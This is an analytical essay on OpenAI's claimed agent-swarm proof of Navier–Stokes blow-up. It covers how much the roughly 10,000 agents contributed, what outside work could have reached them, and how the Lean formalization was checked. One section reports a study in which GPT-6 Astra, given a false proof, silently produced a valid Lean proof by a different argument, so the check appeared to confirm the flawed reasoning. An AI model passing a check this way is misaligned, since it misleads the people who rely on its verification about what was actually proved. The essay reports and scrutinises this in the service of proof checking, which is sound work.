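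So a weak model fails however much computation it has, and a strong one may fail with too little. There is no single correct way to divide the credit between the model and the computation, just as there is no correct share of a rectangle's area that comes from its width. It would be more useful to compare the result with a run that used 1,000 agents instead of 10,000, or one that used 10,000 agents running GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI has published neither.

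The third premise is the weakest. Brown told Patel that nobody knows how long a single agent would need for Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI had not tried it. A lone agent must repeatedly condense its notes, and it may lose something important each time. It can also pursue a mistaken idea for a long time because nothing in its context contradicts the idea. An agent with a different history might notice the error immediately. In Brown's story of the two agents that compared their answers, one was wrong until the other challenged it.

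Groups may also organise themselves in ways that a single agent can't. In 林's summary, Patel asks about hierarchies that emerged in OpenAI's system, including something like middle managers. Brown replies that the particular organisation arose by itself, although OpenAI gave the agents some initial guidance on sensible ways to communicate. If that kind of organisation helped on Navier–Stokes, then using many agents contributed more than speed.

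During the run, OpenAI's staff moved agents into one enormous group and carried findings between groups, so they probably thought this made a difference. That is weaker evidence against Brown than it first seems, because they had just heard that someone else might have solved two Millennium problems. People in a race will choose a faster method even when a slower one would also work, so the staff's choice is better evidence that using many agents saves time than that the proof required them. Carrying findings between groups is somewhat stronger evidence that coordination helped, since it took effort and added no computing power.

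### How long a smaller group might have taken

If the large number of agents "mainly made it quick", its importance depends on how much time it saved. Brown's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose $n$ agents work $n^a$ times as fast as one. An exponent of 1 means no effort is wasted. In Brown's example, four agents finish twice as fast as one, so the exponent is one half.

That example is hard to reconcile with his remark that the gain is only slightly less than proportional, which suggests an exponent of perhaps 0.9. He probably had different tasks in mind for the two statements. He said that the gain depends heavily on the problem: searching the web divides very well among agents, mathematics fairly well, and writing a novel probably very badly.

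The table assumes that 10,000 agents needed 88 hours and shows how long smaller groups would have taken.

| Exponent $a$ | 1,000 agents | 100 agents | 1 agent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 12 days | 37 days | 1 year |
| 0.75 | 21 days | 116 days | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 29 days | 231 days | 40 years |
| 1 | 37 days | 1 year | 100 years |

If the exponent were one half, one agent could have produced the proof in a year with 1.3 billion tokens, a hundredth of what the group wrote. If it were near 1, the group would have wasted almost nothing, but a single agent would have been too slow to be useful. So the worse the agents were at working in parallel, the less the proof depended on having many of them.

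In every row of the table, 1,000 agents would have finished within about five weeks. If Brown is right that adding agents mainly speeds up the work, the other 9,000 saved OpenAI between one and five weeks. Although a delay of that length would hardly matter for a problem that had been open for 90 years, it matters a great deal to a company that thinks its rivals are close behind.

These are extrapolations to 10,000 agents from sixteen that used an older model on much easier tasks, so they could easily be wrong. They also assume that the group was at full size throughout. If it did nearly all its work in the last 38 hours, all the times in the table fall by more than half.

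### Runs with fewer agents

The most useful comparison is OpenAI's own proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, a major result that took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours with the same model, system and staff. But the Euler equations have no viscosity for the blow-up to overcome, and OpenAI had chosen the problem as one of the easier ones, so the Euler proof doesn't show that 100 agents would have been enough for Navier–Stokes.

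Anthropic's work on the Riemann zeta function, from August 2026, used even fewer agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that an employee who was not a mathematician told an unreleased Claude model to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude made all the mathematical decisions. It started from more than 600 ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents. In that run, it found the improved bound on the share of zeros on the critical line but did not prove the hypothesis.

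| Run | Agents | Output tokens | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 130 billion | Blow-up with a smooth force |
| Euler | Nearly 100 | Roughly 1.7 billion (estimate) | Blow-up without a force |
| Zeta function | About 60 | 31 million | More than 66% of zeros on the critical line |

The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 4,200 times as much in total as the agents in the zeta run, only partly because there were more of them. OpenAI used about 170 times as many agents, and each wrote about 25 times as much on average.

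In the zeta run, a small group of agents made a large advance on a famous problem. Claude coordinated subagents, the arrangement Brown considers limited, so important results don't require letting thousands of agents message each other freely.

Anthropic's result is weak evidence of how many agents Navier–Stokes required, because almost everything else was different too. Anthropic used another model on another problem and got a better bound, while the Navier–Stokes agents had to complete an entire construction before they had anything to show. Human mathematicians then read and condensed Claude's argument, and reviewers questioned particular gaps.

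The evidence is also subject to selection, because companies announce the runs that succeed. The success with sixty agents would look much less impressive if a hundred other groups of that size had failed on other famous problems, and nobody outside the companies knows how many such failures there were.

Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University ran their own swarms in August and September 2026. They gave off-the-shelf coding agents a single topic or a whole field to work on, along with scientific papers and computing tools, but supplied no scientific ideas. The standing instruction was to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. The agents checked their work by proof or computation where they could, and a fresh agent reviewed each result.

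Within weeks the agents had written up results in five areas, ranging from optimization to the physical sciences, as notes, draft papers and formal proofs. In a sixth area they proposed laboratory experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimated a full review would take them months. They say some of the work may be wrong or not new. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on the market for almost two months.

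The experiment supports Brown on one point. The two researchers had earlier built tools that kept people more closely involved, and the simple procedure with newer models succeeded where those tools had not. This is consistent with the model mattering more than the setup around it, though the researchers changed both at once.

Their use of a fresh reviewer also suggests one benefit of having several agents. A reviewer that has not seen the search behind an argument is less likely to share its author's assumptions. But this takes two agents, or perhaps a few dozen, not thousands. The runs also spread the agents' effort over many modest results. This is much easier to do in parallel than solving a single hard problem, because agents working on different papers don't depend on each other's work. Gusev and Bernal Neira set out to show what such agents can produce, and say their procedure is neither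 the best nor the most cost-effective.

### Controlled comparisons of groups and single agents

A controlled comparison would give the group and the single agent equal computation. Otherwise a group can win simply because it does more work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) makes this comparison across 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers kept the tools, prompts and computation the same, and compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

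- independent agents, which do not communicate
- a centralised group, in which a coordinator directs the others
- a decentralised group, whose members communicate directly
- a hybrid of the centralised and decentralised designs.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group, as far as anyone outside can tell, was closest to the decentralised design, and Anthropic's zeta run to the centralised one.

Stronger models did better on average under all five designs, which fits Brown's emphasis on the model. The effect of using a group depended on whether the way the agents coordinated suited the structure of the task. A poor match made performance worse, so adding agents can do harm even at no extra cost.

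*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) directly varies the number of agents in groups that build software applications. The average number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose because the overhead of adding more outweighed the savings. The total number of tokens kept growing.

OpenAI's group was more than a thousand times larger than that optimum, which is the group size at which each agent writes least. A larger group could still be more likely to succeed or finish sooner, so a company in a hurry could sensibly go far beyond the optimum. But the result makes it likely that a large part of the 130 billion tokens was used for coordination or repetition.

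Neither study's results transfer easily to the search for a proof. Both used far smaller tasks than an 88-hour attempt on a Millennium problem. More importantly, benchmarks usually report average performance, while an open problem has to be solved only once. A thousand agents could score poorly on average and still succeed if one of them finds the missing idea.

Mathematics also has an advantage over much other work, because an agent can check a lemma without repeating the search that found it. This makes partial results easy to share. But the parts of OpenAI's construction depend closely on each other, as the parts of an application do. A proof search probably suits a large group at first, when there are many ideas to try, and suits it less as the agents commit to a single construction.

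In Anthropic's test on finding software flaws, coordination did not clearly save tokens, which is another reason not to assume that communication saves effort. But finding flaws consists of many small searches, so agents have less to gain from each other's partial results than they would in a long proof.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment would keep the model version and the total number of output tokens fixed, and change only the number of agents that share them. Each group size would need runs with and without messaging. Staff would have to send no follow-up prompts, or the same ones to every group. Each condition would also need several repetitions, because a single success might be luck. In 程's translation, Brown told Patel that even if OpenAI tried Navier–Stokes with one agent, it would have only one more data point.

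If groups that exchanged no messages did as well as groups that did, coordination would have added little. If small groups succeeded as often as large ones on the same budget, the number of agents would have affected only the speed, as Brown believes. Repeating the runs with GPT-6 Astra would show how much the newer model contributed.

Part of this is impossible for Navier–Stokes itself. At 41 tokens per second, one agent would need a century to write 130 billion tokens, and 100 agents would need a year. A group of 1,000 would take about 37 days, so the practical comparison is between 1,000 agents and 10,000. Running each group five times with messaging and five times without would make 20 runs, whose output would cost $130 million at Astra's list price. OpenAI would also have to use a version of the model and a copy of the internet from before the proof appeared.

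Brown is therefore right that a thorough test at this scale would be extremely expensive. He proposed first studying how groups of 64, 128 and 256 agents behave. The Euler problem would suit such a study. At the same price, the output would cost roughly $85,000 a run, so 30 runs with groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would cost about $2.6 million. Ten agents could use up the budget in three weeks.

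OpenAI could learn how many agents contributed important lemmas by tracing each lemma in its logs to the agent that first produced it, which would require no new runs. Even if the lemmas came from only 50 agents, that wouldn't show that the other 9,950 were unnecessary. Nobody could have known in advance which 50 to keep, and some of the others may have saved those 50 time by showing that an approach would fail.

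## What outside work could have reached the system

The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI had trained the model behind them on a vast amount of text. Some of the ideas in the proof may therefore have come from other people.

A system's result is independent of an earlier work if nothing from that work reached the system before it produced the result. The same result can be independent of one work and depend on another. For example, two mathematicians who read the same published paper but never see each other's drafts work independently of each other, but their work still depends on the paper. For the Navier–Stokes proof, the works that matter most are the published papers of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and the unpublished drafts of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

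| Route | What could have entered | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The stored internet | Published papers | Access established; OpenAI has not said what the agents read |
| Public text in the training data | Published papers | Very likely, but OpenAI has not published the data |
| Users' Codex sessions in the training data | The pair's drafts | Denied for the two months before 9 September; untestable from outside for earlier sessions |
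| Prompts | Ideas from the pair's drafts | Denied; the prompts are unpublished |
| The staff's knowledge | Which problem was worth attacking | A rumour prompted the effort; how much it told the staff is unclear |

### The cascade of layers

Many mathematicians who look for blow-up try to find a self-similar flow, which keeps its shape as it shrinks and speeds up. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead add together infinitely many layers of flow, each much finer than the one before. Laín-Sanclemente (2026), in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*, explains the method, which he has used in joint papers with them. In outline:

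1. Begin with a smooth flow, the first layer.
2. Use an outside force to start a second layer, a faint ripple with a much shorter wavelength.
3. Let the first layer deform the second, which makes it grow.
4. Once the second layer is strong, start a third and let the second make it grow. Continue without end.

Each round takes much less time than the last, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 1.

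The method turns a nonlinear problem into an almost linear one. Let $U_{n-1}$ be the sum of the first $n-1$ layers and $u_n$ the next layer. For the Euler equations, subtracting the equation for $U_{n-1}$ from the equation for $U_{n-1}+u_n$ leaves

$$\partial_t u_n + (U_{n-1}\cdot\nabla)u_n + (u_n\cdot\nabla)U_{n-1} + (u_n\cdot\nabla)u_n = -\nabla p_n + f_n.$$

The new layer acts on itself only in the last term on the left. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa choose ripples for which that term nearly vanishes, and they let the force $f_n$ absorb what remains. They already know the older layers, so the rest of the equation is linear in $u_n$. The new layer is tiny compared with the one before it, so they only need to know how the older flow moves and stretches the small region that contains it. They can then replace an equation for the whole fluid with a few ordinary differential equations for the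 layer's position, shape and strength.

The difficulty is the force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layer $n$ has a wavelength of $100^{-n}$, a speed of $10^{-n}$ and a force of size $1000^{-n}$. The speeds add up to a finite total, but the velocity gradient, roughly speed divided by wavelength, is $10^{n}$, so it grows without bound and the flow stops being smooth.

Taking a derivative of the force multiplies its size by about $100^{n}$. The first derivatives are therefore about $10^{-n}$ and have a finite sum, but the second derivatives are about $10^{n}$ and their sum diverges. Every layer's force is smooth, but the total force has no second derivative. The force in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's 2023 result for the Euler equations was about this rough, but the prize problem requires derivatives of every order.

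They came closer with other equations. In 2024 they proved blow-up for fluid moving through a porous medium, such as water in sand, with a force that was smooth in space. *A gentle introduction to the vortex layer cascade method* (2026) also lists their paper with Fan Zheng on the Navier–Stokes equations with a weakened form of viscosity, which again uses a rough force.

Laín-Sanclemente describes a way to make the force smoother by adding layers that cancel its roughest part. Each repetition gives the force more derivatives, and if the number of repetitions grows without limit as the blow-up approaches, the force can become completely smooth. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) adapts the 2024 argument for the porous-medium equation so that the force is smooth in time as well as in space.

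### How much of the method is in OpenAI's proof

The agents could very probably read the 2023 and 2024 papers, although OpenAI has not said when it made its copy of the internet or what the copy contained. The model may also have learned the method in training. So the agents could have known about the cascade without any leak.

Several outside observers think the proof depends on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's effort and Buckmaster and Alpöge's both relied heavily on the pair, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story. Gamburd writes that the machine assembled its strategy "from a human program". Laín-Sanclemente lists both of OpenAI's blow-up papers among the works that use the cascade.

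The proof looks more like a mixture of the two. The core of OpenAI's vortex is self-similar to leading order, so it belongs to the other tradition. The pulses around the core are closer to the cascade: a tiny force starts each one, the surrounding flow amplifies it, and the pulses become finer as the blow-up approaches. But in a cascade, each layer drives the next and this growth produces the blow-up, whereas in OpenAI's flow the vortex blows up and the pulses cancel the infinite part of the force.

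OpenAI's paper cites a different precedent for that cancellation, Daneri and Székelyhidi's use of oscillations in the Euler equations. It also cites earlier research on how waves grow in a background flow, and a published paper by Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol on a different question about Navier–Stokes. The proof therefore draws on published work, whether or not it also draws on the cascade.

The version of the paper that OpenAI released on 8 September does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa in its account of previous work. Five days later, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the paper presented its result as part of a line of research that included their work, so OpenAI had apparently revised it. Neither version establishes what the agents used. The first may have left out a source, and OpenAI may have added the credit later because readers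 asked for it.

OpenAI's paper on its own Euler result cites a construction by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng that places spinning fluid in infinitely many regions approaching a point. Staff put the Euler proof into the prompts of the Navier–Stokes agents. If the proof already contained that citation, the agents had a direct pointer to the published method, but OpenAI may have added the references later, when it prepared the paper for release.

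### Buckmaster and Alpöge's work

Buckmaster is a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic. They describe their collaboration as personal, with no formal involvement by either employer. They wanted to extend Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method from rough forces to smooth ones, and worked for about a year with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In Codex they mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol. They used GPT-6 Astra only to write up and check their arguments.

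Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluid driven by differences in density. They had checked the Euler proof in Lean by 22 August. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster announced the results just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI's agents had finished two days earlier, on 5 September. The pair's papers were not yet public, so the agents could not have found them in any copy of the internet. Any influence from this work must have come through the staff, the prompts or the training data.

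The pair also had not finished a Navier–Stokes proof that the system could have copied. They believed they had proved blow-up for the version with weakened viscosity, but had not yet verified the proof in Lean. Their unforced Navier–Stokes proof came only in November. Even if OpenAI's system had received every draft, its agents would still have had to handle full viscosity. But the drafts could have shown them that the forced route worked and how to make the force smooth.

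Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the approaches appear to be different". Buckmaster disputes this, according to Live Science.

The pair's Euler result has a force and OpenAI's has none, which is good evidence that the agents did not copy the pair's Euler theorem. It is much weaker evidence about the Navier–Stokes proof, which does use a force.

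Similar proofs would not establish a leak either, because two groups that start from the same published papers are likely to produce them without any contact. The evidence would be much stronger if the pair's drafts and OpenAI's proof shared an unusual lemma or choice of parameters that appears nowhere in the literature, but nobody has publicly identified one.

### The rumour

OpenAI and Buckmaster agree that word of his work with Alpöge reached OpenAI before the run. OpenAI says it heard a rumour on 1 September and realised only later that it was about the pair. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote, according to Axios. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after information about the pair's work arrived.

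It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff learned from the rumour. They spread their agents over all the open Millennium problems, which they would have had little reason to do if they had known on 1 September that the rumour concerned Navier–Stokes. This suggests that the rumour was vague at first.

The rumour had become more specific by 6 September. OpenAI says it contacted the pair after finishing its project because the rumour had led it to believe, wrongly, that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, so its staff had connected the rumour with that problem by then. OpenAI says the Euler proof prompted its move to Navier–Stokes a few days earlier, but it has not said whether the staff had also heard by that point which problem the rumour was about.

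Buckmaster had written to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, the earliest day the agents could have finished the Euler proof. He said he and Alpöge had results they were confident in and would publish soon. As he quotes it, the letter doesn't mention a problem or method, but he is well known for his research on fluids, so it could have helped the staff guess what the results were about.

According to Scientific American, he also alleges that OpenAI turned to the forced version of the problem after it learned of the pair's work. He argues that hardly anyone else was taking that route and that a model would not find it within days from the problem statement alone.

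His suspicion is understandable, but the forced route was publicly known. Statements C and D permit a force, and a company testing its model on every version of the problem would naturally include them. The agents could also have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, so they didn't need a hint, though one could have saved time. The allegation would be much weaker if OpenAI sent the first prompts for C and D on 1 September, with those for A and B, and more plausible if it added them days later.

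Even a rumour with no mathematics in it can influence a result. Willison compares the case with computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy has observed that a rumour of a bug is now enough for someone to find it by setting agents to search. A rumour that someone has solved a famous problem makes it easier to justify spending millions of dollars on it. The rumour had at least this much influence on OpenAI, which gave it as one of two reasons for starting, along with the improvement in its model.

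### The Codex sessions

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI on 6 September whether the model had access to their sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He has also said that he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and that he is not accusing anyone.

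The first possibility is that a person or an agent at OpenAI read the sessions during the run. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied this, telling reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web. Bubeck's denial also covers the prompts. OpenAI's use of Codex during the run doesn't connect the two efforts, because using Codex doesn't by itself give one user access to another's sessions.

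If OpenAI published its prompts, outsiders could check whether they contained the pair's ideas. To check what staff had read before writing the prompts, an auditor would also need OpenAI's records of access to user data.

Training is harder to investigate. OpenAI can train its models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but it excludes business accounts by default. It is not clear which kind of account the pair used or whether they had opted out. OpenAI said it trains on "de-identified" data, which normally means data with names and other personal details removed, but a draft without those details would still contain the mathematics.

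On 8 September, OpenAI wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had probably not helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. But according to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI told the New York Times the next evening that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, even through training.

The second statement is much stronger. Its two months start around 9 July, so they cover the most important period, including the breakthrough of 15 August, the Lean version and the write-up. They leave out roughly the first ten months of the project, when by Buckmaster's account the pair were working through the literature and improving preliminary results. The statement, as Smithsonian Magazine quotes it, also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts and not any that Alpöge may have sent from his own account.

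OpenAI has not published how it reached this conclusion. It may have found that the model's training data included no user sessions from after early July. That would explain how it could be certain without tracing any particular conversation, and why its claim is limited to two months. If this guess is right, the earlier statement still applies to older sessions, so an influence from them is unlikely but OpenAI can't rule it out.

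Even without OpenAI's assurance, the timing makes it unlikely that the August proofs directly influenced the model. OpenAI says it started training the model on 28 August, 13 days after the pair's breakthrough. To include their drafts from the start, it would have had to collect, de-identify and select them in that time. OpenAI was still training the model during the run, so it could have added data later, but this would have required even faster work.

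No public evidence shows that the sessions reached the model. Axios also reported Buckmaster's allegation that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off a joint paper because he works for Anthropic, but that dispute is about credit, not what the system received.

Outsiders cannot test whether the older sessions had an effect, because they have neither the model nor its training data. OpenAI could publish the date of the newest user data used to train the model, and the pair could say whether their accounts allowed training. If those answers left the possibility open, measuring the effect would require training a second model without the sessions and repeating the run several times, because a single success or failure could be luck.

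## How the output was checked

Anyone can check the proof, regardless of where the agents got their ideas. To rely on the result, people need to know that the formal theorem is true, that proving it solves the prize problem, and that the written paper's argument for it is correct. A computer can verify the first, but people have to judge the other two.

### The 17-hour formalization

GPT-6 Astra translated the agents' written proof into Lean in 17 hours. OpenAI has not described the procedure, but models normally write a piece of Lean code, check it for errors with Lean, and revise it until Lean accepts it. A long proof breaks up into thousands of small lemmas, so many copies of a model can work on it at once.

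OpenAI must have used many copies of its model to write the code. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives the code's length as about 230,000 lines, which over 17 hours is nearly four lines a second. At a guessed 15 tokens a line, that is 56 tokens of finished code per second. A single copy of a large model could write about that fast only if it never stopped to reason and never made a mistake. Gamburd's higher count of 616,000 lines may include the Euler proof, which OpenAI keeps in the same repository.

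The proof builds on Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics. Mathlib has more than 2.2 million lines by over 750 contributors, according to *Lean*, a slide deck by the language's creator, Leonardo de Moura. Astra wrote about a tenth as much code in less than a day. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's achievement, because Mathlib's contributors edit their work for others to reuse, while OpenAI needed only a proof that passes Lean's checks.

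### What Lean guarantees

Users of Lean have to trust its kernel but not the model that wrote the proof. De Moura points out that Lean has several independent kernels and that anyone can write another, so a false proof that gets through one kernel because of a bug is unlikely to get through all the others.

Lean's kernel can accept a proof that assumes what it should prove. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and users can also add axioms. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements of the prize problems, therefore accepts only proofs that contain no `sorry` and use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

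OpenAI's repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, has instructions for a further check with a program called Comparator. Comparator starts from a short "challenge file" that contains the definitions and the theorem, with `sorry` as a placeholder for the proof. It then checks that the full library proves exactly that theorem using only the permitted axioms. Readers can concentrate on the challenge file and leave the hundreds of thousands of other lines to the computer.

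### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Someone still has to read the challenge file. Rute (2025) recommended such files in the Lean community's online chat because they fix the statement to be proved, but he warned that the statement itself could be wrong.

OpenAI's formal theorem covers statements C and D for every positive viscosity. To compare it with Fefferman's description, a reader has to check how the code defines a smooth function, an incompressible flow, the decay of the initial velocity and the force, and a solution that lasts forever. These are standard notions, but small mistakes in any of them could ruin the result:

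- If the code allowed the force to become infinite at the moment of blow-up, the theorem would be easy to prove and would not answer the prize problem.
- If the code defined a global solution so strictly that no flow could ever qualify, then "no global solution exists" would be trivially true.
- Lean assigns a derivative of zero to a function that has no derivative. A flow with a kink might therefore satisfy the formal equations by accident, unless the statement separately requires the flow to be smooth.

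Such mistakes do happen. In January 2026, before OpenAI's result, someone claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem using a formal statement from a public repository. Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed the claim in the Lean chat, and Skrivan concluded that the statement was probably wrong. He objected partly that it represented how long a solution lasts as a real number, which is always finite, while the prize problem asks about flows that last forever. The repository appears to be the *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* collection, which now marks its statements of the Hodge and Yang–Mills problems as incomplete and not valid targets.

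Nobody appears to have found a comparable mistake in OpenAI's statement. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but the paper it cites instead compares OpenAI's two proofs and accepts that the theorem is correct.

### *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*

In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that a successful Lean proof may give no confidence in the written proof it came from. An AI system formalizing a proof succeeds as soon as Lean accepts any proof of the theorem, whether or not it follows the original reasoning. If the written argument has a mistake, the system has an incentive to find a different argument that works.

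They demonstrated this with a school-level theorem, that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a false proof based on the factorization $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked for a Lean version. The factorization is wrong because at $x=0$ the product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Anyone who looked only at the result would think that Lean had confirmed the false proof.

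For Navier–Stokes, they compared one fixed version of OpenAI's code with the paper by hand in two places. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies there, and it reported one in each place after about three minutes. They told the model in their prompts that they suspected a mistranslation, which makes it more likely to report one. But they print the formulas and the code side by side, so readers don't have to rely on the model's answer.

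The first mismatch is in a lemma about the oscillating pulses. The lemma solves the equation $N\varphi=F$, where $F$ is a smooth function with average zero on a square whose opposite edges join up, and $N$ is the derivative in one fixed direction. It bounds the derivatives of the solution $\varphi=N^{-1}F$ by those of $F$. If $\|F\|_{C^r}$ denotes the largest value that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches, the two versions are

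$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}},\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The Lean version is weaker than the paper's because it needs one more derivative of $F$, but the paper's version is also correct. If $F$ is split into waves of frequency $k$, control of $m+4$ derivatives bounds the size of each wave by a constant times $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Solving the equation can multiply that size by about $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by $|k|^m$, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. In two dimensions the sum of $|k|^{-3}$ over all frequencies is finite, which is enough for the proof. The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it uses a general lemma from elsewhere in the code that sums $|k|^{-4}$ instead.

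The extra derivative does not affect the theorem. The function $F$ is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof works with the weaker bound.

The second mismatch is in the proof that two smooth flows with the same start and the same force must be the same flow. OpenAI needs this step to get from its vortex to statement C, because it rules out some other flow that stays smooth. Let $w$ be the difference between the two velocities and $\pi$ the difference between the pressures. The aim is to show that $w$ is zero. Both proofs restrict attention to a ball with a radius of about $R$, using a function $\chi_R$ that falls smoothly from one to zero, and then let $R$ grow. They have to show that the pressure does little work at the edge of the ball, which means that the integral $I=\int \pi\,w\cdot\nabla\chi_R$ must be small. The two bounds are

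$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{paper: } |I| &\le C\left(\frac{B^{3/2}+\sqrt{B}}{R}+\frac{B^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right),\\
\text{Lean: } |I| &\le C\left(\frac{(1+\sqrt{B})(1+AR)}{R^2}+\frac{B^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $A$ measures how steeply $w$ varies inside the ball, and $B$ measures the size of $w$. Bastounis and colleagues show that neither bound follows directly from the other. The paper cites a textbook theorem about certain integral operators, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators, which is why its bound has the extra $A$. Astra probably chose the simpler fact because it couldn't just cite a book in Lean and had to find each fact in a library or prove it.

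Both bounds are good enough, though. Another inequality in the paper bounds $B$ by about $A$, plus a term that vanishes as $R$ grows. So when $A$ is large, the main term in either bound is at most a constant times $A^{3/2}/R$. Friction removes energy from $w$ at a rate proportional to $A^2$, which outweighs that term except for a remainder that also vanishes as $R$ grows. The Lean bound is slightly stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

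The two mismatches show that the Lean code is not a faithful translation of the paper. They don't affect the theorem or show a mistake in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that they do. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct" and that the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other.

They are right about that, but "no confidence" is too strong here. A formal proof that follows the paper's outline and succeeds with slightly weaker lemmas is fairly good evidence that the outline works, but much weaker evidence that any particular line of the paper is correct. A referee could reasonably spend less time checking whether the strategy can succeed and more time checking the individual estimates.

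Before a translator can put a sentence into Lean, it has to decide exactly what the sentence means, which can depend on whether some mathematical object is well defined. In the theoretical part of their paper, Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving such ambiguities in general is harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No program can do that in every case. Their result limits methods that would have to work for all possible texts, but it doesn't prevent people from settling what one 165-page paper means.

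They add that translating the Lean proof back into English would not settle the matter, because someone would then have to check the translation. That's true, but the translation would at least describe an argument that Lean has already accepted, so any mistake would be in the description of that argument.

They did not examine the Euler proof closely but think it very likely has substantial mismatches too. OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the paper.

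### A simpler proof by people

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have done the most to make the proof understandable. They first explained OpenAI's construction in a two-part exposition. On 27 November, 80 days after OpenAI's announcement, they completed a simplified proof that readers can follow without OpenAI's paper.

Lei and Ren keep two ideas that they credit to OpenAI. The first is a way to adjust the vortex in one region without disturbing the flow elsewhere, by keeping five totals, such as angular momentum, at the right values. The second is a pair of conditions on the vortex under which two families of pulses, added in the right proportions, can cancel the infinite part of the force.

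They change much of the rest:

- The original construction corrected the vortex again and again and added up infinitely many corrections. They assemble it exactly in a finite number of steps.
- They choose a new flow for the region outside the core, in which the energy of motion along the axis nearly balances the energy of motion around it. This removes three stages of the original construction.
- OpenAI improved the pulses in cycles, with each cycle working on the error that the last one left. Lei and Ren combine these corrections into one operation that turns a guess into a better guess. They prove that it always brings two guesses closer together, so there is exactly one guess that it leaves unchanged, and that is the solution they use.

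For the last change, Lei and Ren also had to cut off the highest frequencies at each step. The operation loses derivatives each time, as the lemma about $N$ does, so repeating it could eventually leave nothing under control. The cutoff restores the lost derivatives, and the error it introduces is harmless at fine enough scales.

To replace whole stages of the construction, Lei and Ren had to understand what each stage was for. Confirming that each line follows from the last would not have been enough. Their proof also makes the mismatches between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code less important, because mathematicians no longer depend on OpenAI's paper for a written argument. The simplified proof still runs to more than 115 pages.

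Other specialists understood parts of the construction sooner. Within ten days of the announcement, three mathematicians had proved that a vortex of this kind cannot blow up under an analytic force. They needed the construction's main features for this proof, but not every estimate.

| Stage | Who did it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the proof | About 10,000 agents | 88 hours |
| Writing it in Lean | GPT-6 Astra | 17 hours |
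| Comparing two passages of the paper with the Lean code | Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen | Within 4 weeks of the release |
| Explaining the proof and then simplifying it | Lei and Ren | Within 80 days of the release |

The last two times are upper limits because neither team has said how many hours it worked. The table compares delays, not effort, since the agents did far more work in 88 hours than two people could do in 80 days. Still, readers waited about 18 times as long for the simplified proof as OpenAI took to find and formalize the original. Adding agents shortened the search, but a person needs the same time to understand a proof however many others are reading it.

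### The proof without a force

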